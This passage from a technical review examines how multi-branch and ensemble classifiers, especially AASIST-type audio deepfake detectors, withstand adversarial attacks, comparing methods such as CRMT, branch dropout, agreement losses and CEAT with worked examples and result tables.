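Yang and colleagues based Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) on their bound. It first changes the final layer to separate what each branch learns from how much weight it gets. Within each branch, the vectors that represent the classes have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and separate numbers set the branch's weight for each class.

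The first step trains the whole network with the usual classification loss plus a term that mainly improves the weaker branch. If branch $m$ gives class $k$ the score $s_k^{(m)}$ and the correct class is $y$, the extra term for one input is

$$\log\sum_{m=1}^{2}\frac{\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\bigl(s_k^{(m)}\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(s_y^{(m)}\bigr)}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 3 in the first branch and by 0.5 in the second. The sum inside the logarithm is $e^{-3}+e^{-0.5}\approx 0.66$. Raising the first branch's lead by 1 lowers the sum only to 0.62, while raising the second's by the same amount lowers it to 0.27. Training therefore reduces the sum most by improving the second branch.

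The second step freezes the branches and adjusts only the weight given to each, to raise the guaranteed minimum attack size averaged over the training data. The method strengthens the weaker branch and sets the weights to resist attacks, but neither step penalises disagreement, so it does not make the branches check each other.

The Kinetics-Sounds results show how removing a branch compares with attacking it. The figures are percentages of videos classified correctly. Gradient Blending is an older method that gives each branch its own training loss.

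| Training | Unaltered | Sound removed | Sound attacked | Picture removed | Picture attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 61.6 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 63.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 68.2 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 69.8 |

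Gradient Blending made the network much less dependent on the sound, but the network gained only 4.7 points when the sound was under attack. Adversarial training gained 25.9 points under attack but only 3.2 when the sound was missing. After CRMT, the network did slightly better without the sound than without the picture, so a removal test would no longer identify the sound as dominant. But attacks on the sound still did far more damage than attacks on the picture.

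CRMT's benefit was also uneven across datasets. Under projected gradient descent on both inputs, using a smaller attack than in the single-input tests, Yang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

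CRMT alone helped a great deal on Kinetics-Sounds but hardly at all on UCF101, where one branch processes still images and the other processes motion. Adversarial training did better than CRMT on all three datasets. Adding CRMT to adversarial training gained 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds but only about half a point on the other two. Evening out the branches therefore looks like a poor substitute for adversarial training, though it can supplement it.

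In further tests, the first step did the most to balance the branches. The second step alone made little difference, probably because the weaker branch had not yet learned enough to justify giving it more weight.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues later tested the version with adversarial training under a stronger attack, which also tries to break the match between sound and picture. Across eight networks, this version came second to their own training method, which was 2.28 points more robust on average. In the same tests, defences that included adversarial training beat those without it by 10.9 points.

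### Dropping branches at random

Another way to make a classifier rely on its branches more evenly is to disable randomly chosen branches during training, so that the others learn to work without them. *FractalNet* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) is the closest precedent for a network like AASIST3, because its image classifier has parallel paths that share one input. Larsson et al. disabled paths to stop the classifier from using one path as an anchor and another only to correct the first.

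In half of the training batches, each input to a merging point was dropped with a probability of 15%, but at least one was always kept. In the other half, only a single path through the whole network was kept. The merging points average only the remaining paths, so the dropped ones don't distort the average by counting as zeros. A detector that merges by maximum could likewise take the maximum over its remaining branches.

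On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this method combined with ordinary dropout cut the error from 35.3% to 28.2%. The deepest path alone had an error of 29.1%, nearly as low as the full network's. The method's advantage disappeared when Larsson and colleagues enlarged the training data with shifted and mirrored images. They did not test the network under attack.

Most later versions deal with missing or noisy inputs:

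- *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses sound and video cues to pick one voice out of a mixture. Training supplies both cues a third of the time and each cue alone a third of the time.
- The 2022 sentiment study disturbs only the dominant input, language. In a chosen part of each batch, it removes the language from half of the examples and adds noise to the other half.
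- Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ModalImmune*, deliberately destroy the information from selected inputs during training, and report better resilience to removed and corrupted inputs.

*What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) combines separate pretraining with input dropping. Each branch first learns the task from its own input. The network then averages the branches' outputs and continues training with one input missing at random.

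They also describe a limit that no training can overcome. If $X$ and $Z$ are the two inputs and $Y$ is the label, the conditional mutual information $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ measures how much $Z$ adds to what $X$ reveals about the label. If it is zero, a good enough branch for $X$ can fully replace the branch for $Z$, but if it is large, losing $Z$ must hurt performance. This limit does not apply to branches that share one input, because each could in principle learn to use all the evidence.

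Yang and colleagues tested this method on Kinetics-Sounds. Accuracy without the sound was 46.7%, about double the figure for ordinary joint training, but accuracy under an attack on both inputs rose only from 26.8% to 31.3%. Training a classifier to work without one branch's input seems to do little to protect it when a branch sends a strong false signal.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (2022) goes further by sending each image to one of four branches at random, during both training and use, so no branch can dominate across many inputs. But the paper attributes much of the protection to the random choice, which has no gradient for an attacker to follow, and predicts that the network would still be very vulnerable if the choice were differentiable. This is gradient masking, which an attacker could probably get around by averaging the gradients of all four branches.

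### A separate loss for each branch

With a single loss on the merged output, a branch learns little once another branch gets the answer right. Suppose branch A gives the correct one of two classes a lead of 4 and branch B gives it no lead. The merged probability of the correct class is 98.2%, and the training signal that reaches B is proportional to the remaining 1.8%. If B had its own loss, the signal would depend on B's own probability of 50% and would be about 28 times as strong.

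*Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022) uses this idea to prepare networks for missing inputs, training them on all inputs together and on each one separately. The paper acknowledges that this can only ensure that the combined network does no worse than a network with one input. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) instead adds a loss that evens out the damage from corrupting each source, and leaves adversarial attacks to future work.

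Yang and colleagues tested accuracy under attack, with mixed results. On Kinetics-Sounds, a version of the 2022 method raised accuracy under an attack on both inputs from 26.8% to 34.5%, and Gradient Blending raised it to 34.4%. Gradient Blending also raised it from 5.6% to 17.4% on VGGSound, but lowered it from 43.1% to 20.5% on UCF101, where accuracy on unaltered videos rose. A branch with its own loss learns to classify clean inputs, and may do so using features that are easy to disturb.

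### Reducing sensitivity directly

Because sensitivity matters under attack, a developer can also measure it and train the classifier to reduce it. To estimate how much an attack on each input would raise the loss, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues multiply the size of the input's features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to those features. Their method, VARMAT, combines adversarial training with a penalty on the gradients for all inputs. Inputs with larger gradients contribute more to the penalty, so training reduces their vulnerability more.

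Adding the penalty to four fast forms of adversarial training raised accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under projected gradient descent from 55.8–63.8% to 65.6–68.6%. An undefended network scored zero under the same attack. On a dataset of written and spoken digits, the average gain was about 5 points, compared with about 6 on CMU-MOSEI, but no version got above 11.1%.

Defending only the most vulnerable input worked less well. Penalising it alone gave lower accuracy than penalising every input, and training on attacks against the video alone did worse than ordinary adversarial training in three of the four cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found a similar problem in models that combine camera images with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. Adversarial training on the images alone often made the models more vulnerable to attacks on the LiDAR data, and training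 on attacks against both worked much better.

The VARMAT results come mostly from attacks on the encoded features, and an attacker may not be able to produce those features by changing the raw data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also give an example of a misleading score. When they penalised the product of gradient and feature size, accuracy under the feature attack rose to between 72.8% and 75.8%. But the size of that attack was a fixed fraction of the feature size, so a network could shrink the attack by shrinking its features. Under an attack on the inputs, the same networks scored between 2.8% and 29.5%.

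### Supporting the weakest member of an ensemble

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method for further training an ensemble of image classifiers that already has some defence. They compute attacks against the ensemble as a whole, then assign each attacked image to one member for training, favouring members that already give the correct class a high probability. With eight members, the one that gives the correct class the highest probability gets the image about 50% of the time, the next 25% and the last 0.4%.

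One method penalizes the member that errs most. When the ensemble misclassifies an image, the method finds the highest probability $p$ that any member gives to a class and adds $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss. A probability of 90% for a wrong class adds 2.3, and a probability of 50% adds 0.7. This penalty is the closest in this section to the one that Viakhirev and colleagues recommend for confident branches, but it applies when the ensemble is wrong, whereas theirs would apply when the other branches contradict the confident one.

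Deng and Mu tested the method with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, on four existing ensemble defences. The table gives each ensemble's robust accuracy in percent when it averages its members' outputs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images.

| Existing defence | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | CIFAR-100 before | CIFAR-100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 17.9 |
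| DVERGE | 39.2 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| SoE | 32.7 | 34.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| CLDL | 37.0 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 14.4 |

Most of the gains are small, and one ensemble got worse. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 17%" is relative: accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3% for ADP under projected gradient descent. It reached only 42.3% without the penalty, and 41.3% when the attacked images were given mostly to the members that were worst at them. The weakest member benefited from a check on its confident errors, but the ensemble did better when its stronger members were given most of the hard examples.

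In the same experiments, averaging the members' class probabilities beat taking their maximum in all 20 comparisons under AutoAttack. For CLDL on CIFAR-10, averaging scored 37.0% and the maximum scored 15.3%. AASIST may lose less by taking a maximum, because its final layer can still give a large value little weight.

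## Whether the other branches survive an attack on one

Cross-checking can correct a fooled branch only if the other branches still classify the recording correctly. This is the argument's third premise, and whether it holds depends on how often the branches fail on the same inputs.

### Shared errors in a majority vote

Suppose three branches vote on whether a recording is fake, and each is wrong on 20% of recordings. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of recordings and all three on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong on 20%, the same as a single branch. If their errors are independent on half of the recordings and always coincide on the other half, the majority is wrong on 15.2%.

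Errors can overlap in a more damaging way. If the branches only err two at a time, the two wrong branches outvote the third every time. The three error rates add up to 60%, so the majority is wrong in 30% of votes.

| How the errors overlap | Correlation between two branches' errors | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10.4% |
| Half independent, half shared | 0.5 | 15.2% |
| Always all three together | 1 | 20% |
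| Always exactly two together | 0.375 | 30% |

These percentages describe recordings that arrive by chance. An attacker can try many altered versions of one recording and needs only one that most branches get wrong. Suppose every version has a 20% chance of fooling each branch, independently of the other branches and versions. After 20 versions, the attacker has an 89% chance of having fooled most branches at once, compared with 99% for a single branch. Voting halves the error rate on chance recordings but gives little protection here, even though the errors are independent. An attack that follows the gradient needs fewer attempts, because it moves directly towards inputs on which the errors coincide.

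An attack on one branch can also make the majority vote less accurate without affecting the other branches. If the attack always fools one branch and the other two still err independently on 20% of recordings, the majority is wrong whenever either of them is, which is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. The third premise holds here, but either of the other two branches alone would be more accurate than the vote.

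### Theorems on majority votes

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove two limits on how often such a vote can fail. A Rashomon set is the collection of different models that all come close to the best achievable accuracy on a task. The theorems take an odd number $k$ of these models and assume that, on attacked inputs, each errs with a probability of at most $p$, where $p$ is below one half. If the errors are independent, then

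$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the expression in brackets is 0.8, so the limit is 51% for three models, 8.6% for eleven and 0.9% for twenty-one. The limit is loose when there are few models (the exact figure for three is 10.4%), but it shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

The second theorem allows the errors of any two models to have a correlation of up to $\rho$:

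$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{v}{v+k\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}.$$

Here $v = p(1-p)(1-\rho+k\rho)$. If the errors are correlated, $v$ grows with the number of models, so extra models help only up to a point. With $p = 0.2$, the theorem's upper bound on the vote's error rate approaches 15% for a correlation of 0.1 and 47% for 0.5 as the number of models grows. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.14, the theorem no longer guarantees that a vote beats a single model with a 20% error rate, however many models vote.

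Both theorems formally cover deliberate attacks, because they define $p$ and $\rho$ on the attacked inputs. But the attacker chooses those inputs and can pick ones that raise both numbers, so models that err independently on ordinary data may err together under attack.

The condition that $p$ stays below one half is also hard to meet. Hsu and colleagues attacked small decision trees one at a time on three datasets, changing a single yes-or-no feature of each input. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree but one, so those trees were wrong more than half the time under attack. The theorems therefore describe what a defender would have to measure under attack, but they do not show that a diverse set of models will meet the condition. The researchers say that no single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

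Another of their experiments is more favourable to redundancy. They picked up to ten trees whose predictions differed as much as possible and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. As they added trees, the attack became less effective, and accuracy on the attacked inputs rose for the best tree, the worst tree and the average. But a majority vote fails once just over half its members do, and fooling that many is easier than fooling all ten. The search was also exhaustive, and so slow that they stopped at ten trees. An attacker facing neural branches can avoid such a search by adding up the branches' gradients.

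### Branches that share an input

Yang and colleagues assumed that each branch has its own input when they derived the minimum attack size for two branches. The following derivation extends their result to a shared input and is not in their paper.

As before, let both branches have a margin of 1, and let the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ add up to 4, so that the correct class leads by 4. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two margins with respect to the shared input. The length $\tau$ of each gradient is the branch's sensitivity. A small change $\delta$ to the input alters the lead by $(c_1g_1+c_2g_2)\cdot\delta$. The smallest change that removes the whole lead therefore has size

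$$r=\frac{4}{\|c_1g_1+c_2g_2\|}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{c_1^2\tau_1^2+c_2^2\tau_2^2+2c_1c_2\tau_1\tau_2\cos\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The formula is exact for linear branches and approximate for networks, whose gradients turn as the input changes. With both sensitivities equal to 1, it gives these sizes:

| Angle between the gradients | Weights 3 and 1 | Weights 2 and 2 |
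|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 120° | 1.51 | 2.00 |

If the branches' gradients point in the same direction, evening out the weights doesn't change the size of the smallest successful attack. If the gradients are at 90° to each other, it raises that size from 1.26 to 1.41. Turning the gradients from 0° to 90° has a larger effect, adding 0.26 with uneven weights and 0.41 with even ones. In this example, the angle between the gradients therefore matters more than the balance of the weights. The contribution shares in the AASIST3 study are an attempt to measure balance and contain no information about the angle.

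The figures for 90° also apply to a joint attack on two separate inputs, such as a video's sound and picture, because changes to the two alter different numbers and so are always perpendicular. Branches with separate inputs get this separation automatically, while branches that share an input have to be trained to produce it. If nobody has measured the angle, the only safe assumption is that the first row applies.

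The problem remains if a detector takes the maximum, calling a recording fake whenever either branch does. An attacker would then have to eliminate both margins, and the smallest change that does so has size 1 at 0° and 1.41 at 90°, whatever the weights.

Hsu and colleagues prove that an attack of size $\eta$ computed against a linear model with weights $\hat w$ lowers the margin of another linear model, with weights $w$, by $\eta\,\|w\|\cos(w,\hat w)$. In the earlier example, branch A had the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and branch B had (3, 2, −1, −2). Their cosine is 5/18, or 0.28, so the most efficient attack on A lowers B's margin by only 28% as much as A's. If the cosine were 0.9, B's margin would fall by 90% as much.

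Alignment also makes it hard to attack one branch in isolation. If the branches' gradients have a cosine of 0.9, a change that fools the first branch without altering the second branch's score must be 2.3 times as large as the most efficient attack on the first. With a cosine of 1, no such change exists. An attacker who only cares about the final decision has no reason to isolate a branch and would follow the weighted sum of the gradients.

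### One encoder for all branches

Any change to the waveform can reach all four of AASIST3's branches, because they share an encoder. A shared encoder can also make branches that use different features vulnerable to the same change. Suppose it turns two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into the features $z_1=10x_1$ and $z_2=x_2$. One branch computes $z_1+z_2$ and the other computes $z_1-z_2$. Their gradients with respect to the features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, but their gradients with respect to the input are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11° apart. The encoder is so sensitive to $x_1$ that lowering $x_1$ is nearly the best attack on either branch. Evidence that branches specialise in different features would therefore not rule out a shared weakness.

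This complicates the attack on B2 that Viakhirev and colleagues expect to succeed. A change that fools only B2 may not exist. If the gradients are closely aligned, the attacker doesn't need one either, because a change that fools B2 also fools the other branches, and they would then agree on the wrong answer when cross-checked.

The closest measurement comes from Hsu and colleagues, who tested ten image classifiers on photographs of animals. All ten use the same frozen encoder, but each has its own small trained modules and reaches its decision through different features. They attacked each classifier in turn with projected gradient descent, then gave the altered images to the other nine.

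| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All ten, on unaltered images | 97.3% |
| The one under attack | 44.0% |
| The other nine, on the same altered images | 61.7% |

Although the attack was aimed at only one classifier, the other nine lost 35.6 points, two thirds of the 53.3 points that the attacked classifier lost. Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer because switching to another classifier recovers 17.7 points, but for a cross-checking system, a 35.6-point drop is a serious loss of correct evidence. The result probably understates the danger, because the attack ran for only ten steps and never targeted several classifiers together. An important difference from AASIST3 is that each of these classifiers can make a decision alone, whereas AASIST3's branches learned to contribute to a joint decision.

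### Adversarial tests of AASIST-type detectors

AASIST itself has little resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) used full knowledge of a detector to make small changes to the waveforms of 600 fake recordings it had caught. Three standard attacks got 94% to 95% of the fakes past AASIST and raised its EER from 1.2% to between 46.5% and 61.9%, about as bad as random guessing or worse.

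The same attacks succeeded 73% to 98% of the time against RawGAT-ST, which also uses parallel graphs, and 83% to 100% of the time against Res-TSSDNet, which has no graph branches. The designs can't be ranked by these rates, because the researchers adjusted the number of attack steps for each detector. But AASIST's two branches were not redundant enough to stop an attack on the whole network, and the attacker did not have to find out which branch was dominant.

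Kayhan and Yan measured only the final decision, so their results don't show whether one of AASIST's branches failed or both did. To test the third premise directly, researchers could attack the whole network and then examine each branch separately. They could train a small classifier on each branch's output, using ordinary recordings, and count how often it still recognises the attacked fakes. They could also compute the angle between the branches' gradients at the waveform. If the classifiers for three of AASIST3's four branches still recognised most of the fakes, cross-checking could use the correct evidence from those branches.

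The weakness is common among speech detectors. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared twelve of them on five datasets. Without an attack, the six that take raw audio as input rated a random fake more suspicious than a random genuine recording 75% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%. Under projected gradient descent, the average fell to 9%. After retraining on attacked recordings, two of the six averaged 76% across a mixture of attacks.

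Kayhan and Yan also tested a defence that does not depend on branches. It lightly cleans each recording with a generative model and compares the detector's scores before and after. A large shift suggests an attack, and the system then cleans the recording more strongly. On AASIST, this cut the sum of the EERs for ordinary and attacked recordings from 53.8% to 5.6%. In a smaller test against an adaptive attack, the sum was 25.0%, compared with 20.0% for simply rounding the sound values. A consistency check between branches could also lose much of its apparent benefit against an adaptive attack.

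Detectors trained separately, with nothing shared, give an idea of how independent branches can be, and the results vary widely. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024) reports that how well attacks transfer depends on how well the target detector handles the type of audio. On the In-the-Wild dataset, which differs from the training data, AASIST and a smaller version of it were more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the other two detectors. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used stand-in detectors to compute attacks on fake singing. Against detectors the researchers had no access to, including AASIST2, these attacks had an average success rate more than 13% higher than that of earlier attacks.

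The choice of encoder can greatly affect how well a detector withstands an attack. *Malafide* (2023) introduced an attack that passes fakes through a computed sound filter, and tested it on systems that combine speaker verification with one of three fake-speech detectors. When the filter was computed against the detector in use, the combined EER reached 11.2% for AASIST, 7.0% for RawNet2 and only 1.6% for a detector whose encoder had been pretrained on unlabelled speech. The system with the pretrained encoder also withstood the filters computed against the other two detectors, while the RawNet2 system was vulnerable to every filter. An attack on one network can therefore leave a second one working, but an attack on the second may still break the first.

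Components that do different jobs can be even more independent. *Malacopula* (2024) computed filters that help a fake voice pass as a particular speaker. The filters worked against three speaker-verification systems, but in almost every case AASIST, a spoofing detector, detected the fakes better when they were applied. The attack on one component left extra traces that another could detect, as cross-checking requires.

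That advantage may disappear when an attack targets both components. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) tested a modified AASIST on ASVspoof 5, which includes fakes with both kinds of filter. It measured a detection cost, where 1 is no better than giving every recording the same answer. For one type of fake, the cost was 0.43 without filters, 0.87 with a Malafide filter, and 1 with both a Malafide and a Malacopula filter, although Malacopula filters alone had made the original AASIST more accurate.

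## Training branches to agree

The argument's fourth premise is that if some branches keep the right evidence during an attack, training or fusion can make that evidence determine the classifier's output. The simplest way to train for the cross-checking that Viakhirev and colleagues recommend is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the branches' outputs differ.

### The agreement loss

For two branches, A and B, the training loss becomes

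$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\cdot\tfrac12\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)+\mathrm{KL}(p_B\,\|\,p_A)\bigr].$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss on the merged output, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the branches' class probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, measures how much the probabilities $q$ differ from $p$, and is zero only if they are equal. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, so the loss averages $\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p_B\,\|\,p_A)$.

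Suppose branch A gives a recording a 0.9 probability of being fake and branch B gives it 0.6. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_B)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.226.$$

The other direction gives 0.311, so the average is 0.269. If the recording is fake and the merged output is 0.75, the task loss is $-\ln 0.75\approx 0.288$. With $\lambda=1$, adding the disagreement brings the total loss to 0.56, nearly double the task loss.

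The penalty ignores the label, so it would still be 0.269 if the recording were genuine. It disappears whenever the two scores match, whether B rises to 0.9, A drops to 0.6, or they meet at some other value. Its gradient pushes B's raw score up about 1.6 times as hard as it pushes A's down, so B, the less confident branch, moves more. Viakhirev and colleagues want the opposite, to restrain the confident branch.

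With four branches, a majority can reverse this. If one branch gives 0.9 and the other three give 0.3, the penalties summed over all pairs push the confident branch's score down about 2.1 times as hard as they push each of the others up. This happens even if the confident branch is right.

### Why agreement might help

A recording is either genuine or fake, whichever branch examines it. If two branches disagree about an unaltered recording, at least one is wrong, and the penalty can expose the error even if the recording has no label.

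Comparing the branches works best when they err independently. If each is wrong on 20% of recordings, exactly one is wrong on 32% and both are wrong on 4%, so disagreement reveals most of the errors. If they always make the same errors, they never disagree, and all the errors go unnoticed.

*Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* (Qiao, Shen and colleagues, 2018) builds on co-training, an older method that uses agreement between classifiers to learn from unlabelled data. Co-training assumes that each input has two views, such as data from two sources, and that either view is enough to identify the class. Two classifiers, one for each view, should then agree on every natural input. The method works best if the views are independent within each class.

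If the branches agree on ordinary inputs, disagreement between them could also help detect attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that treats inconsistency between models for different tasks as a sign of an attack. An agreement loss could reduce false alarms in such a system, but the system would miss attacks if the loss also made the branches agree on attacked inputs.

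### Two identical branches

If A and B are exact copies, the penalty is zero on every input, so it does nothing to make them differ. Any change to the input that fools A then also fools B, and the merged output is no harder to fool than one branch alone. The penalty is also zero if both branches always give each class a probability of 50%.

Branches can agree without being copies. Suppose two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in ordinary recordings. Branch A uses only $x_1$, and branch B applies the same rule to $x_2$. Their outputs match on all ordinary recordings, but an attack that changes only $x_1$ doesn't affect B. The gradients of A and B are at 90° to each other, while the gradients of copies point in the same direction. The penalty is zero for both pairs on the training data, so it doesn't favour branches that can check each other over copies. A shared encoder probably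 makes copying easier, since every branch can use the same features.

Researchers who train networks with few labels have run into this problem. Qiao and colleagues write that "there is no point in training two identical networks", and report that rewarding agreement alone can make networks collapse into each other. *Dual Student* (2019) warns that adding a consistency constraint directly can have the same effect. *Conflict-Based Cross-View Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) therefore trains two networks to make consistent predictions but adds a loss that makes their internal features less similar.

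Qiao and colleagues' own remedy uses adversarial attacks. They reward agreement on unaltered images, and they also alter each image to fool one network and train the other to classify the altered image as the first network classified the original. Each network therefore learns to withstand attacks on its partner. This comes close to what cross-checking needs, but they designed it to improve learning when only 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had labels. The training attacks take a single step against one network at a time, so they do not prepare the pair for an attack on both.

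A developer who checks only accuracy on ordinary data may not notice a collapse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles with penalties that encouraged or discouraged differences between the members' predictions. Discouraging differences often did not harm ensembles of large networks, and sometimes helped. One of their measures of difference is also the one Qiao and colleagues used to reward agreement. Abe and colleagues did not test attacks, so the members of an ensemble that performed well in their experiments could still share weaknesses.

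### A direct test on gold prices

Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, tested an agreement loss under attack. The task was to predict from 15 days of Shanghai gold prices whether the price would rise or fall the next day. Ma turned each 15-day window into two images, a chart of prices and trading volume and a grid of 15 technical indicators, such as moving averages.

Each image goes to its own branch, and a final layer combines the branches' features into a prediction. Each branch also has a small output layer that makes its own prediction, which only the agreement loss uses. This loss has the form given above, except that it halves the raw scores before computing the probabilities and multiplies the final penalty by four. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.75 and 0.55, and the penalty is 0.36 instead of 0.27.

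Ma attacked the trained networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel in one or both images by at most one grey level out of 255. The table shows Matthews correlations between predictions and outcomes, averaged over eight training runs, for a small convolutional network on days when the price moved by at least 0.8%. A value of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means they are no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong.

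| Network | Unaltered | Indicators attacked | Chart attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, images stacked | 0.107 | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.285 |
| Two branches, no penalty | 0.100 | 0.058 | −0.048 | −0.078 |
| Two branches, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.090 | 0.063 | −0.051 | −0.080 |
| Two branches, $\lambda=1$ | 0.103 | 0.064 | −0.070 | −0.098 |

Separate branches made the network more robust, but the penalty added almost nothing. It helped slightly when the indicators were under attack and hurt slightly in the other two cases. Under an attack twice as large, the network with $\lambda=1$ did slightly worse than the one without a penalty in all three cases. When Ma repeated that test on days with a price movement of at least 0.6%, the network with the penalty did slightly better in all three. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

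Ma also tested ResNet-18, a larger network already trained on a large set of photographs. Changing the indicators by one grey level, with the chart untouched, reversed essentially every correct prediction and made the network's correlation −1.000. This happened with or without the penalty for disagreement. This dependence on the indicators is the kind of single point of failure that Viakhirev and colleagues fear.

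Ma's measurements suggest that the penalty achieved so little because the branches came to agree by giving both directions nearly equal probability. In the small network, on the 0.6% data, the two branches predicted the same direction on 28% of days without the penalty and on 80% or more with it. But their average confidence in their own predictions fell to about 51%, and those predictions were no better than chance.

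The loss makes this likely because it trains only the merged prediction on the correct answers. It rewards the branches' own output layers only for matching each other, which they can do by always answering close to 50%. Without the penalty, these layers receive no training, so their 28% agreement is not a meaningful baseline either.

So the experiment is a fair test of this particular loss, but it provides little evidence about branches that have each learned the task. A better test would also give each branch its own classification loss, to penalize constant answers. AASIST3 has the same difficulty, because its branches do not produce separate predictions. A developer would have to add an output layer to each branch and train it on labels before an agreement loss could usefully compare the branches.

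The task also limits what the experiment can show. With equal numbers of rises and falls, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 55% correct predictions, so neither branch has much correct evidence to overrule the other.

### Extra weight for disputed examples

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between the members of an ensemble to weight training examples, rather than pushing the members towards the same output. When two of three members disagree about an example, their method, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), gives that example more weight in training the third, because the third member's vote would decide the outcome.

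Let $x$ be an original image, $\tilde x$ a version altered to fool the whole ensemble, and $y$ the correct label. Member $a$ outputs the probabilities $f_a$, and the other two members give the correct class the probabilities $h_b$ and $h_c$. The training loss for member $a$ is

$$\begin{aligned}L_a={}&\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_a(\tilde x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2\\&+\mu\,e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

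The first term is the cross-entropy loss CE of ordinary adversarial training. The second rewards correct answers on original images, and the third rewards member $a$ for giving the altered image the same probabilities as the original. The exponential factors increase the last two terms when the other members disagree. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set both the weight of a term and how steeply it grows with disagreement.

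In the most robust version, $\mu$ is 5. If the other two members give the correct class of the altered image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the factor in the third term is $e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$. If they give it 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is about 55. If both give it 0.9 or both give it 0.1, the factor is 1, because the third member is then unlikely to change the ensemble's decision.

With three small image classifiers, this version of CEAT classified 85.74% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 51.75% under AutoAttack. Six earlier ensemble defences scored between 34.70% and 47.71% under the same attack. A version with $\lambda=5$ and $\mu=1$ classified 89.14% of unaltered images correctly, but only 46.74% under AutoAttack.

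Li and colleagues also added their two terms to each earlier defence. ADP trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes, and the added terms raised its robust accuracy from 36.05% to 42.97%. Stronger defences gained less, and FASTEN, the strongest, improved only from 47.71% to 48.57%.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of disagreement. The researchers did that in a separate test, which removes parts of the loss:

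| Training loss | Unaltered images (%) | Projected gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| With the third term, unweighted | 83.11 | 59.74 |
| With the third term, weighted by disagreement | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| With both extra terms, unweighted | 85.32 | 58.43 |
| With both extra terms, weighted by disagreement | 85.74 | 59.25 |

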